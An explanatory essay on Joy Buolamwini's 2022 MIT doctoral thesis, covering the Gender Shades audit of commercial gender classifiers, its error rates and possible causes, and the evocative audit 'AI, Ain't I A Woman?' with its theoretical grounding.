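# Joy Buolamwini's PhD thesis on evocative and algorithmic audits (MIT, 2022)

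## The thesis and the problem it addresses

*Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022) is the doctoral dissertation of Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist and poet who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that uses research and art to expose harm from AI systems. The thesis addresses how to show that such systems discriminate and how to get people to act on it. Researchers already had the algorithmic audit for showing discrimination. It systematically tests how well an algorithmic system performs, often separately for different groups of people. Buolamwini argues that the results of these audits are not enough to make people act. She proposes also using evocative audits, which show what a system's failure means for particular people through art and personal testimony.

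Buolamwini wrote the thesis for a PhD in Media Arts and Sciences at MIT. She defended it in October 2021, and it is dated February 2022. Her supervisor was Ethan Zuckerman, who had by then moved from MIT to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The other committee members were Hal Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology at Harvard, and Catherine D'Ignazio, who taught urban science and planning at MIT.

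In the abstract on the defence notice, MIT Media Lab's *Joy Buolamwini Dissertation Defense*, Buolamwini promised two algorithmic audits and two evocative ones. In the final abstract she names only one of each: Gender Shades, a test of commercial software that labels faces "male" or "female", and "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", a video poem about the errors of such software on famous Black women. She also offers an account of the strengths, limits and risks of each type of audit, for artists, advocates and academics who want to combine them.

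### How the work began

Buolamwini encountered the problem as an undergraduate, when a robot she had programmed could not detect her face. She had to use her white roommate's face to finish the assignment, as she recalls in *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, a 2018 newspaper column. In October 2015, as a graduate student, she proposed the Aspire Mirror for a course on turning science fiction into real objects. The project's page, *Aspire Mirror*, lists a half-silvered mirror, a monitor, a web camera and an existing software library for detecting and tracking faces. The camera was meant to follow the user's face so that an animal or a quotation would appear over its reflection.

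In a 2019 essay republished by Google Arts & Culture, Buolamwini writes that the software at first had trouble following her face consistently, a less complete failure than most retellings describe. One night, as a last resort, she put on a white Halloween mask and saw herself as a lion in the mirror. When she took the mask off, the software stopped detecting her face. It detected her lighter-skinned colleagues almost immediately, and she used a lighter-skinned volunteer to demonstrate the piece. A later project that let people paint on a wall by moving their faces reused the code and had the same trouble with darker-skinned people.

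Her explanation is that the software had learned to recognize faces from a collection with too few like hers, so the mask fitted the learned pattern better than her own face did. This is plausible, but an art project with a cheap webcam cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of lighting or exposure, and she did not treat it as a controlled test.

Police use of face recognition turned Buolamwini's irritation into a research programme. In 2016 she read *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report for which the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law had sent more than 100 records requests to police departments. The Center estimated that law enforcement face recognition networks covered 48 per cent of American adults, or over 117 million people. It found only two agencies that had made their purchase depend on accuracy tests or thresholds, and no independent testing for racial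 differences in error rates. Two major vendors admitted that they did not test for these differences either.

Buolamwini told the story of the mask in a TED talk that year. She expected someone to check her claims, so she then ran her speaker photo through several companies' software. Most of the systems found no face in it, and the ones that did labelled her male.

### Three tasks, three kinds of failure

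Failing to detect a face and classifying a woman as male are errors at different tasks, though news coverage tends to call both tasks "facial recognition". *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) sorts the tasks by the question the software is used to answer.

Face detection software determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. It can miss a face or draw a box around something that is not one. Later steps usually depend on detection, so if the software misses a person's face, there may be no further result for that person.

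Gender classification is one way to identify what kind of face an image shows, and its typical error is a wrong label. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, in a passage reprinted by the Rubin Museum, Buolamwini points out that software can detect how people present themselves through hair, clothing and accessories, but not how they understand their own gender. A label is therefore "wrong" when it differs from the one someone chose.

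Face recognition is used to determine whose face is in an image. It includes verification, which compares a face with one claimed identity (as when unlocking a phone), and identification, which searches a stored gallery of faces for a match. The software can match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. In a police search, a false match may make an innocent person a suspect.

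The Aspire Mirror failed at face detection, Gender Shades measured gender classification, and the police searches that worried Buolamwini used face recognition. Even Zuckerman confuses two of these tasks in *Hope and Joy*, a blog post he wrote the day after the defence, where he says the software failed to "recognize" her when it had failed to detect her. The distinction matters because a high error rate at one task does not measure the error rate at another. Extending the mirror's failure to police searches requires the further premise that a common cause, such as unrepresentative collections of faces, affects all three tasks, and this has to be tested for each one.

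### The coded gaze

Buolamwini calls what these failures have in common the coded gaze. In the thesis, the term means "the ways in which discrimination and other harms are embedded into algorithmic systems". In her earlier TED talk (Amara transcript), it was simply her term for algorithmic bias. Her 2018 column tied it to the conscious or unconscious priorities and prejudices of the people who design AI, and her 2019 essay tied it to those "who have the power to shape technology". The 2019 wording is closest to the phrase's origins, since she called the coded gaze a "cousin concept" of the male gaze and the white gaze in an interview with Mosley, *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*.

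The thesis's wording suits an audit better than the older wordings do, because someone who tests a system from outside can show that it does harm but can't tell from its outputs what its designers wanted or overlooked. Buolamwini's example in her 2019 essay is a hiring tool that Amazon built and scrapped. The tool had learned from ten years of hiring data and marked down applications that contained the word "women", which could have happened without anyone at Amazon intending it. The older wordings still have some use because they direct attention to who chose the data and who decided that the product was good enough to sell, but these are questions for an investigation of the company.

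### Where audits come from

People tested institutions for discrimination from outside long before AI. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations worked with researchers to document how often discrimination occurred. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on information to persuade people. In some towns, residents ran the surveys, on the theory that people trust and act on knowledge they have gathered themselves.

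In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large audits in which real people looked for homes so that researchers could measure how race affected their treatment. Later researchers preferred correspondence studies, in which the applicants exist only on paper. In a well-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with résumés, systematically varying the race suggested by the applicant's name. Applicants whose names suggested they were Black got fewer callbacks. Such studies are cheaper and allow tighter control, but they don't need help from the people who suffer the discrimination, and Vecchione and colleagues consider the loss of that partnership a real drawback.

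Algorithmic audits take their name and part of their method from audit studies such as résumé studies. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) quotes Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, who define an algorithmic audit as collecting and analysing the outcomes of a fixed algorithm by running a mock population of users through it. A résumé study changes only the name on the résumé, so a gap in callbacks reveals discriminatory treatment. An audit that compares error rates between groups uses photographs of different people, which differ in many ways at once. A gap in error rates shows that the product works worse for one group, which is reason enough to fault it, but it doesn't identify the cause.

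Audit researchers have since brought the people affected back into audits to some extent. For example, *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools that researchers designed with teachers in Hawai'i, treats lived experience as one of the ways users find harms.

### Why the groups have to cross

Comparing groups can hide harm if the groups are poorly chosen. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this point about American discrimination law, and she used the term "intersectionality" for the way race, sex and other categories combine. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examines, among other cases, a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. The trial court found no sex discrimination because the company had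 hired white women. It told the plaintiffs to take their race claim to another suit, whose plaintiffs included Black men. The court said they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both" (quoted in the appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*).

An invented factory with 1,200 workers shows how completely the harm can vanish:

| Group | Workers | Laid off | Rate |
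|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 820 | 100 | 12% |
| White women | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Black men | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Black women | 20 | 20 | 100% |

A company can lay off 10 per cent of its women and 10 per cent of its men, and 10 per cent of its Black workers and 10 per cent of its white workers, while laying off every Black woman. Reporting a face classifier's errors separately by skin type and by sex can hide the same kind of disparity, which is why Gender Shades reports them for the two together. This practice was still uncommon when Buolamwini finished the thesis. Bandy's 2021 review of 62 audits listed discrimination against intersectional identities among the subjects that needed more work.

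### From measurement to action

In her thesis, Buolamwini credits algorithmic audits with exposing technical failures and supplying evidence that discrimination is systematic. She first objects to their "decontextualized metrics". A reader cannot learn from an error rate of 30 per cent alone where the software is used or what happens when it makes a mistake. Vecchione and colleagues recount a dispute that illustrates the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have set the confidence threshold at 99 per cent, as the company recommended for public safety uses. The ACLU answered that it had used the default, 80 per cent. How much the 28 errors mattered depended on which setting police officers would use, and that could not be determined from the count.

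Metrics also leave out how failures affect people, since a misclassified photograph counts as one error whether the person in it would shrug or feel humiliated. And audits by themselves, Buolamwini writes, "do not necessarily lead to stakeholder engagement" that could reduce the harm. So she adds the evocative audit, which shows an audience a person's encounter with a failing system. It must contain a counter-demo, a recorded demonstration of the failure, so that others can bear witness to it. Zuckerman describes the algorithmic audit as dispassionate and covering many test cases, while the evocative audit has "an N of one", which makes it hard to generalise from but shows somebody whom the system affects. The evocative audit cannot replace the algorithmic one, because a single recorded failure may be a fluke and it takes a count of failures across many cases to show otherwise.

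Some parts of the argument are better supported than others. There is plenty of empirical evidence that audits find systematic failures; 21 of the studies in Bandy's review dealt mainly with discrimination. The claim that an error rate omits the harm to people is close to true by definition. The claim about action is also empirical, but much harder to establish. The thesis claims only that audits do "not necessarily" lead to action, which a single ignored audit would confirm. But the case for evocative audits also requires that audits often stall because their audience does not grasp the harm, and that a work of art can change this.

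Buolamwini relies mainly on her own experience here. She told TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* in 2023 that research "was not enough" for her to teach everyday people. In *Unmasking AI*, in the chapter that appeared as Literary Hub's *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, she writes that papers could reach academics and industry practitioners, but she needed something more for the public and for officials who might buy such systems. Her judgement deserves some weight because she tried both approaches, but it is not a comparison between people who saw only the numbers and people who also saw the film. The figure in her abstract, that the two cases reached over a million people, does not show how many of them did anything.

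Even if metrics are not enough, art may not be what is missing. In response to police forces buying untested software, the Center on Privacy & Technology recommended making public funding depend on accuracy and bias tests. Under such a rule, an audit would have consequences even if hardly anyone had read it. This does not refute Buolamwini, who does not present the evocative audit as the only remedy, but it narrows her claim, because the method fits best where the obstacle is that people do not know or do not care.

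Other parts of the argument are value judgements, which experiments cannot settle. One is that being mislabelled by a machine is a harm even if it has no further consequences. Another is that the people affected should have a say in what counts as failure, and that the findings should reach them as well as engineers and regulators. Here Buolamwini draws on Black feminist epistemology, which takes lived experience seriously as a source of knowledge, and on the standpoint of the "outsider within", the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's phrase for Black women who work inside institutions that do not fully accept them and who see things there that insiders miss. Zuckerman takes the point to be that dispassionate reason is not the only way to question a powerful system. But in *Unmasking AI* Buolamwini expressly denies that all interpretations are valid. Readers who share all of these values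 may still doubt that a poem will change a company's product, and a company may fix its product for fear of bad publicity even if its executives share none of them.

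## The algorithmic audit and how Gender Shades carried it out

Gender Shades is the algorithmic audit in Buolamwini's doctoral thesis, but she began it years earlier. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* dates the project to 2016, when her trouble with face detection led her to make it the subject of her master's degree. The first version appeared in her master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini, 2017). People usually cite the later conference paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research.

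Gender Shades audited commercial gender classification services from outside the companies, without access to their code or training data. It sent photographs to the services, compared each answer with an existing label, and counted the mistakes separately for four groups. In her master's thesis, Buolamwini says she chose gender classification because companies sold it with confidence and it was cheap to test. An auditor can also check the answer immediately, unlike a prediction that someone will commit a crime.

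### Why the audit needed new photographs

Developers usually test face software on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with known answers. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two. IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, contained 500 public figures at the time, 79.6 per cent of them lighter-skinned. Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, was 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned among the 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. Only 22 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score 95.6 per cent.

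The master's thesis suggests how the benchmarks became skewed. Adience's makers took photographs from Flickr and found the faces with detection software, so a detector that missed darker faces would also have kept them out of the benchmark. IJB-A's makers avoided face detectors, but they used public figures, who are mostly men and have more photographs online if they come from countries that get more press coverage.

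Buolamwini built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) from the websites of national parliaments because politicians are public figures, their portraits are free to use for research, and some parliaments have many women. Rwanda's parliament had the highest share of women in the world, 61.3 per cent, and Senegal and South Africa ranked next among African countries. Iceland, Finland and Sweden also ranked high and supplied most of the lighter-skinned members. The benchmark contains one portrait each of 1,270 people. They include about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men, based on the percentages in the 2018 paper.

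Official portraits are an easy test because the lighting is steady, the pose is nearly fixed and the face is neutral or smiling. Buolamwini and Gebru chose them for that reason and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

Gender Shades sorted people by skin type because racial categories change between countries and over time, and because people in one category can have very different skin. Another reason was that default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. The paper used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. It has six types, from very pale skin that burns easily (type I) to dark skin that never burns (type VI). For the master's thesis, one person without training in dermatology had labelled the photographs. For the 2018 paper, three people, including the authors, labelled them, and a surgical dermatologist, Helen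 Raynham, decided the final labels.

Gender Shades then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". Confusing type V with type VI was therefore harmless, but confusing III with IV would still put someone in the wrong group.

### The test and its results

In April and May 2017 they ran PPB through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on their own populations. None of the three companies published accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation. The percentages of each group that the software mislabelled, as Buolamwini and Gebru report them, were:

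| Service, April–May 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft had the lowest overall error rate, 6.3 per cent, but that figure does not show the large differences between groups. Its system misclassified about 56 of the 271 darker women, 19 of the 318 darker men, 5 of the 296 lighter women and none of the 385 lighter men, for a total of 80 errors among 1,270 people. If the errors had been spread evenly, about 17 of them would have been on darker women.

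Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for women and 12.9 per cent for darker-skinned people. The rate for darker-skinned women was about double, which can't be seen when gender and skin type are measured separately.

The paper defines its error rate incorrectly, though this does not affect the finding. Buolamwini and Gebru call the rate "1-PPV", or one minus the positive predictive value. That value, also called precision, is the share of people given a particular label who are labeled correctly. For darker women, it would be calculated from all the darker faces that the software called female, including men's.

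The figures fit much better if they are read as the share of each group that the software got wrong. On that reading, IBM made about 94, 38, 21 and 1 mistakes in the four groups. These add up to 12.1 per cent of PPB, and the resulting error rates for women, men, darker people and lighter people are within about a tenth of a percentage point of those in the paper. IBM's software would also have called 215 darker people female, of whom 177 were women. That is a precision of 82.3 per cent, exactly the figure the paper lists as IBM's "true positive rate" for darker women. "Gender Shades" seems to have swapped the names of the two measures. In her master's thesis, Buolamwini counts errors as the share of each group mislabelled.

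The table's rate of 6.0 per cent for Face++ on lighter women is probably wrong. It is too low to be consistent with the company's overall rates for women and for lighter people, which imply a figure between 9 and 10 per cent. The master's thesis gives 9.86 per cent.

Microsoft's error rate for darker men also differs between the two versions of the audit. It was 1.7 per cent in the thesis and 6.0 per cent in the paper. The new skin labels cannot explain this, because the rate for all men rose too, from 0.9 to 2.6 per cent. But no company's error rate for darker women differs by more than about one percentage point, so the main result changed less than some of the smaller ones.

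### Could the photographs explain the gap?

About 97 per cent of the darker-skinned people in PPB sat in African parliaments, and about 87 per cent of the lighter-skinned people in Nordic ones. Comparing results by skin type therefore largely means comparing African official portraits with Nordic ones. The Nordic portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, which could have made them easier to classify.

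Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits. These were about as sharp as the Nordic ones, had the most consistent pose and lighting in PPB, and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker women and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0 per cent of the darker women and at most 0.5 per cent of any other group. IBM's software mislabelled 33.1 per cent of the darker women, 5.7 per cent of the darker men, 1.6 per cent of the lighter men and none of the lighter women.

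This subset has only about 27 lighter women, so error rates of zero for them are weak evidence that the software is perfectly accurate on this group. Software with a true error rate of 10 per cent would get all 27 right about one time in 17. But even 10 per cent would be far below the rates for darker women, so Gender Shades justifiably concludes that differences between the parliaments' photographs do not fully account for the gap.

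*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) wrongly gives the South African figures of 23.8, 36.0 and 33.1 per cent as the results for PPB as a whole.

### Is skin tone the cause?

The software rarely mislabelled darker men in the South African portraits, although they had similar skin to the darker women and the same photographers. Skin tone could still have caused the errors on women's faces, because software biased towards labelling darker faces "male" would produce the same pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru did not settle the cause, but they suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the companies' training data.

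In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of skin tone directly. Most of them worked at IBM Research, so their employer had an interest in the result, although they thank Buolamwini for comments. The terms of use did not allow them to use PPB, so they rebuilt it with 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. In August 2018, IBM's service still mislabelled 17.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women in this set, and no more than 1.5 per cent of any other group.

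The team then changed only the skin in each portrait. They separated each image into brightness and colour and found that nearly all the variation between lighter and darker skin lay in brightness. One method shifted the brightness of all the skin by the same amount. A slower, more realistic method reshaped the spread of brightness values to match a target skin type. Of 212 darker-skinned women, the first method corrected the label for 5 and the second for 9. The team concluded that skin type by itself has a "minimal effect".

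That conclusion is a little too strong. Most of the 212 women already had the right label, so lightening the skin could correct only the others. The team counts 33 misclassified darker women elsewhere in the paper, which means the more realistic method fixed about a quarter of the errors. It also moved the average score for darker women slightly towards "female", a shift unlikely to be due to chance. Skin tone seems to have mattered somewhat, but most of the errors remained after the skin was lightened.

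Hair length was the next possible explanation, since 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair. IBM's software was right for 75 per cent of darker women with short hair and 92 per cent of those with long hair, compared with 90 and 99.5 per cent for lighter women. Short hair was also more common among the darker women (72 per cent) than among the lighter women (46 per cent). These figures imply that if both groups had had the lighter women's mix of hair lengths, the error rate for darker women would have fallen from about 20 per cent to about 16 per cent, still more than three times the lighter women's 5 per cent.

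The team also trained classifiers on faces with the hair cropped out, and the gap persisted. The experiment shows that a gap can arise even when hair isn't visible, but it did not test IBM's commercial software, which may still have relied on hair.

Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a face that was enough to produce a "female" label. Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, and they suspected that the software had learned from images of celebrities wearing heavy makeup. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a simple classifier they built themselves and mainly explains correct labels. They recommended training data that varied by ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status, and were not defending the products.

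Results in the master's thesis also suggest that skin colour alone doesn't explain the errors. PPB had only 15 darker women from Nordic parliaments, and Face++ and Microsoft mislabelled none of them. Buolamwini rightly warns against estimating an error rate from so few people. Still, if Face++ had been as likely to err on these women as on darker women generally, its chance of getting all 15 right would have been less than 1%. Some other difference between the African and Nordic women, or between their portraits, probably affected the results too.

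Buolamwini also tested a research classifier linked to the Adience dataset alongside the commercial services. Lighter women and lighter men each made up more than 40 per cent of the Adience photographs, yet the classifier mislabelled 31.3 per cent of lighter women in PPB and only 0.3 per cent of lighter men. She concluded that a group's share of the training data may not be the only factor that affects accuracy.

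Later accounts often explain the failure with more confidence. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes it as "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices". Imbalanced training data probably contributed, but Gender Shades could not establish this because the companies did not disclose their training data.

### Objections to the labels, the scale and the task

The audit used only the labels "female" and "male", which Buolamwini and Gebru call reductionist. They assigned the labels based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They chose these two labels because the companies' products gave no other answers and the documentation did not explain whether the answers referred to sex or to gender identity. This was reasonable for testing the products as sold, but it means that software could score perfectly in all four groups and still mislabel every non-binary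 person.

Buolamwini argued in her master's thesis that gender classification software detects only how people present themselves. Her example is software that has learned to associate short hair with men and is then used on a population where women usually wear their hair short. She wrote this a year before the IBM team noticed the short hair in their own results. She also questions whether anyone should use gender classification at all, however accurate it becomes.

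The Fitzpatrick scale is coarse, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white and the other three must cover most of humanity. PPB adds to this problem because Buolamwini deliberately chose countries near the two ends of the scale. Her master's thesis labels only 54 of the 1,270 people as type IV, a type she illustrates with people from the United States, India, Peru and the Philippines. The audit therefore gives good evidence about the two ends of the scale and very little about the middle. She called the scale a starting point and hoped to add parliaments from Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East.

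The audit also covers only one task, gender classification. A test of face recognition needs several photographs of the same person, and PPB has only one of each person. Buolamwini and Gebru asked for further work to see whether the gaps appeared in other tasks. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) takes up that question and treats accuracy at the two tasks as separate lines of research. The best-known evidence on face recognition comes from a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, false match rates in that evaluation differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. This is directly relevant to Buolamwini's worry about police searches.

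### Tests since then

All three companies released new versions of their software in 2018, so the 2017 rates can't be taken as those of current products. Researchers have since looked for similar disparities, often in other kinds of systems.

The work closest in subject is *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (October 2025), by Bahiru, Sinshaw and Moges. They examined five widely used gender classification datasets and found that all of them under-represented some intersectional subgroups. The models they tested still misclassified women more often than men. In response, they assembled a dataset of real photographs that equally represents 189 combinations of age, race and gender. If the Adience result is a guide, equal representation may not close the gap in error rates.

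*Ask Me Again Differently* (August 2025) tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models, mostly small open ones including LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, were given yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person in a photograph looks polite. The paper compares their answers across the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale, which is finer than Fitzpatrick's. The chance of a "yes" differed between shades in every model tested. The statistical test shows that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not measure their size. There is also no correct answer about who looks polite, so the results cannot be compared with the error rates in Gender Shades.

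Image generators create pictures of people, so there is no photographed person to mislabel. In February 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* measured the gender and skin tone of the people that two generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, depict when given neutral prompts.

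## The evocative audit and how "AI, Ain't I A Woman?" was made

Gender Shades counted errors across four groups of unnamed people. An evocative audit names a person and shows her face next to the software's output. Buolamwini's thesis describes this as "humanizing the negative impacts" of algorithmic systems. Testimony or art conveys why the output matters. The audit must also include a counter-demo, a recording of the failure, so that the audience can see it for themselves.

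### What a counter-demo counters

Technology companies sell products by demonstrating them. In the chapter of *Unmasking AI* that Literary Hub published, Buolamwini takes Steve Jobs's iPhone presentations as her model. Jobs told his audience what the phone could do and then showed them, using examples chosen to tempt them. Buolamwini had thought of demonstrations as celebrations, in which a failure was just bad luck, until she started collecting failures on purpose. Like a product launch, her recordings visibly test a working system on a chosen example, but they do so to show the system's limits.

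Buolamwini made the white mask recording in response to headlines praising progress in computer vision. In Zuckerman's description of it, a system finds a lighter-skinned woman's face perfectly but fails to find Buolamwini's. When Buolamwini puts on a featureless white mask, the system responds immediately. A recording of her bare face alone would not have shown that the camera and software were working, which the other woman's face shows, or that the software could find a face-like shape where Buolamwini was sitting, which the mask shows.

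Neither the recording nor the Aspire Mirror establishes the cause of the fault. Buolamwini said in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Unmasking A.I. Injustice, with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023) that she had also wondered about reflections, shadows, the angle and her pose. A mask differs from a face in shape and texture as well as colour, and a short clip can make an intermittent fault look constant.

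### From a scorecard to a poem

After Gender Shades made the news, Buolamwini wanted people to feel what the errors meant for a particular person. She started with the superhero film *Black Panther*. Deborah Raji, then her research intern, ran the cast's faces through the AI systems of five companies, in a small audit they called the Black Panther Face Scorecard. Buolamwini focused on Lupita Nyong'o, Letitia Wright, Angela Bassett and Danai Gurira, because the systems in her earlier research had done worst on darker-skinned women. The software got some of the actors' genders or ages wrong and failed to detect some faces. IBM's system estimated that Bassett, who was in her late fifties in the photograph, was between 18 and 24.

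Colleagues smiled at the scorecard, and Buolamwini decided that superheroes were too far removed from everyday life. She turned to six real women:

- Sojourner Truth, who had been enslaved and campaigned for abolition and women's rights
- Ida B. Wells, a journalist who documented lynchings
- Shirley Chisholm, the first Black woman in Congress
- Michelle Obama
- Serena Williams
- Oprah Winfrey

She looked online for widely used pictures of them, and Raji ran these through several companies' systems, including those of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft.

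Buolamwini first saw the results in a spreadsheet. She writes that seeing the women's faces next to labels like "clean shaven adult man" was different from reading their names there, and that it embarrassed her. The results were the same, so her reaction differed because of how she saw them. This is the closest her account comes to comparing the two kinds of audit, although it involves only one person, who already admired the women.

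*Unmasking AI* describes these outputs, which come from different tasks:

| Photograph | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sojourner Truth | "gentleman" (Google) | Describing an image |
| Serena Williams | "male" | Gender classification |
| Michelle Obama as a schoolgirl | "toupee" | Describing an image |
| Oprah Winfrey when young | No face detected | Face detection |

Gender Shades did not test Google's software or any image descriptions, so its error rates do not measure how common labels like "gentleman" or "toupee" were.

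Buolamwini first planned an explainer video like the one she had made for Gender Shades. She would speak as an analyst and present the results as examples of misogynoir, the scholar Moya Bailey's word for the ways people insult or discriminate against Black women specifically. She showed a draft to a teaching assistant in a film class, who asked what had motivated her. She said she wanted people to see what it means when companies' systems label people in ways they can't control. He asked whether she had considered writing a poem instead. She had written poetry for years but mostly kept it private. The first lines of the new poem came to her the next morning.

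The explainer format was useful to Brooklyn tenants who opposed a face recognition system at their building. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), Buolamwini recalls them telling her that her website had helped them explain the issue to older neighbours. But the poem let her speak as someone whom software had mislabelled. The label "male" reminded her of children asking whether she was a boy or a girl, and "toupee" reminded her of the chemicals that had straightened her hair.

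To make the counter-demos, she uploaded pictures to the companies' public demonstration pages and recorded her screen, including the wait for each result. Anyone with a photograph and an internet connection could try the same thing, which helped guard against trickery. This safeguard was temporary, because once a company updates its software, nobody outside can repeat the test on the old version.

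### The title and the words

The title refers to a speech that Truth gave at a women's rights convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. She may never have asked the question it is famous for, "Ain't I a woman?" The question is missing from a newspaper report from that year and comes from a version that Frances Gage, the convention's president, published in 1863. In Gage's version, a man says women need help getting into carriages, and Truth answers by pointing to her own arm and her years of farm work. Calling her a "gentleman" is an especially pointed error given this speech. Buolamwini counts Truth among the makers of counter-demos, which fits because one strong woman is enough to refute a claim that all women are weak.

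The poem's text on MIT Black History mixes praise for the six women with questions about whether machines can see them as Buolamwini does. It seems to name the companies through the puns "Amazonians", "Windows", "Deep Blues" (Deep Blue was IBM's chess computer) and "Faces increment scars". The last probably means Face++, since "++" increments a number in many programming languages. Wells, a precedent for the poem's own combination of numbers and testimony, appears as a "data science pioneer" who used statistics against lynching and for whom each entry in the data was "a person worthy of respect".

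The poem's text includes few of the software's labels. Buolamwini mentions a wig, a bouffant and a toupee, but of Oprah she says only that some algorithms "fault her", so the audience has to watch the recordings to find out how. The printed poem alone would not meet the thesis's definition of an evocative audit, because it lacks the counter-demo.

### Similar works

Artists had used failing technology in this way before. *Interrogating AI Bias through Digital Art* (Gaskins, 2022) describes a 2013 project in which Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin used a Polaroid camera and old film to show how poorly the film rendered dark skin. Because the film had expired, the pictures are weaker evidence of how it performed when new.

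Mimi Ọnụọha's installation *Us, Aggregated 2.0* is closer to Buolamwini's poem. It groups framed photographs of women that Google's image search had labelled "girl" around a picture of a mother. The women look like a family, but their only connection is that an algorithm grouped them. Like a counter-demo, the work displays the output of a real commercial system. Kyle McDonald's *Facework*, an app that "auditions" people for jobs based on their looks, instead simulates a system the artist wants people to worry about. It can show people what being judged this way feels like, but it can't show that an employer's software judges people this way.

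*ImageNet Roulette*, by Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, falls between the two. They built the classifier themselves but trained it on an existing research dataset, so its insulting labels are evidence about the dataset. Users could upload photographs of themselves for it to label. Buolamwini made another spoken piece, "Voicing Erasure" (2020), about speech recognition software that makes more mistakes with Black speakers.

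### The theory behind the method

The thesis draws on Black feminist epistemology, which Collins (1989) contrasts with positivist research. Positivist researchers are expected to keep their distance from the people they study, set aside emotions and values, and test claims through adversarial debate. Collins describes four other criteria, and although she was writing about social science, each supports a feature of the evocative audit.

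One criterion is concrete experience. Collins quotes Hannah Nelson, a Black woman for whom "distant statistics" matter less than "the actual experience of a sober person". This criterion supports building an audit around individuals and having Buolamwini narrate it. But it supports her testimony better than her use of the other six women, because she knows what it is like for software to misread her. The six women do not describe their reactions in the poem, and three of them died before the software existed.

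Collins also holds that people test claims through dialogue. Her example is call and response, in which listeners answer a speaker and everyone is expected to take part. Such testing can be strict. Ruth Shays, another woman she quotes, recalls that elders uncovered lies by making people "tell their part many times". The counter-demo suits this criterion because viewers can examine it and, while the demonstration pages were available, could repeat it. However, viewers cannot question a finished film, so any dialogue has to take place outside it.

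The ethic of caring values individuality, emotion and empathy, which supports choosing a poem over an analyst's script. For Collins, emotion indicates that a speaker believes what she is saying. A sincere speaker can still be wrong, and Collins does not treat emotion as sufficient. In her example of a church service, the congregation judges how the preacher speaks, but the ideas must also agree with what the congregation already knows.

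Her final criterion is personal accountability, which means that people must answer for their claims and that it matters who makes them. She cites Zilpha Elaw, a nineteenth-century preacher who said that every case of slavery indicates an oppressor as well as an oppressed person. Similarly, Buolamwini performs under her own name and shows which companies' systems produced the labels.

The idea of the "outsider within" explains why someone in Buolamwini's position might notice these failures. Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, first describes Black domestic workers, who knew white families intimately but could never belong to them. She then applies the idea to Black women in sociology, who tend to notice two problems in the field's accounts of the world. One is omission, where Black women are missing from the facts, and the other is distortion, where they appear in a form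 they do not recognise. The poem shows omission when software finds no face in Oprah's picture, and distortion when software calls Truth a gentleman. Buolamwini had enough training to build with standard face detection software, and she saw where it failed when she used it on her own face.

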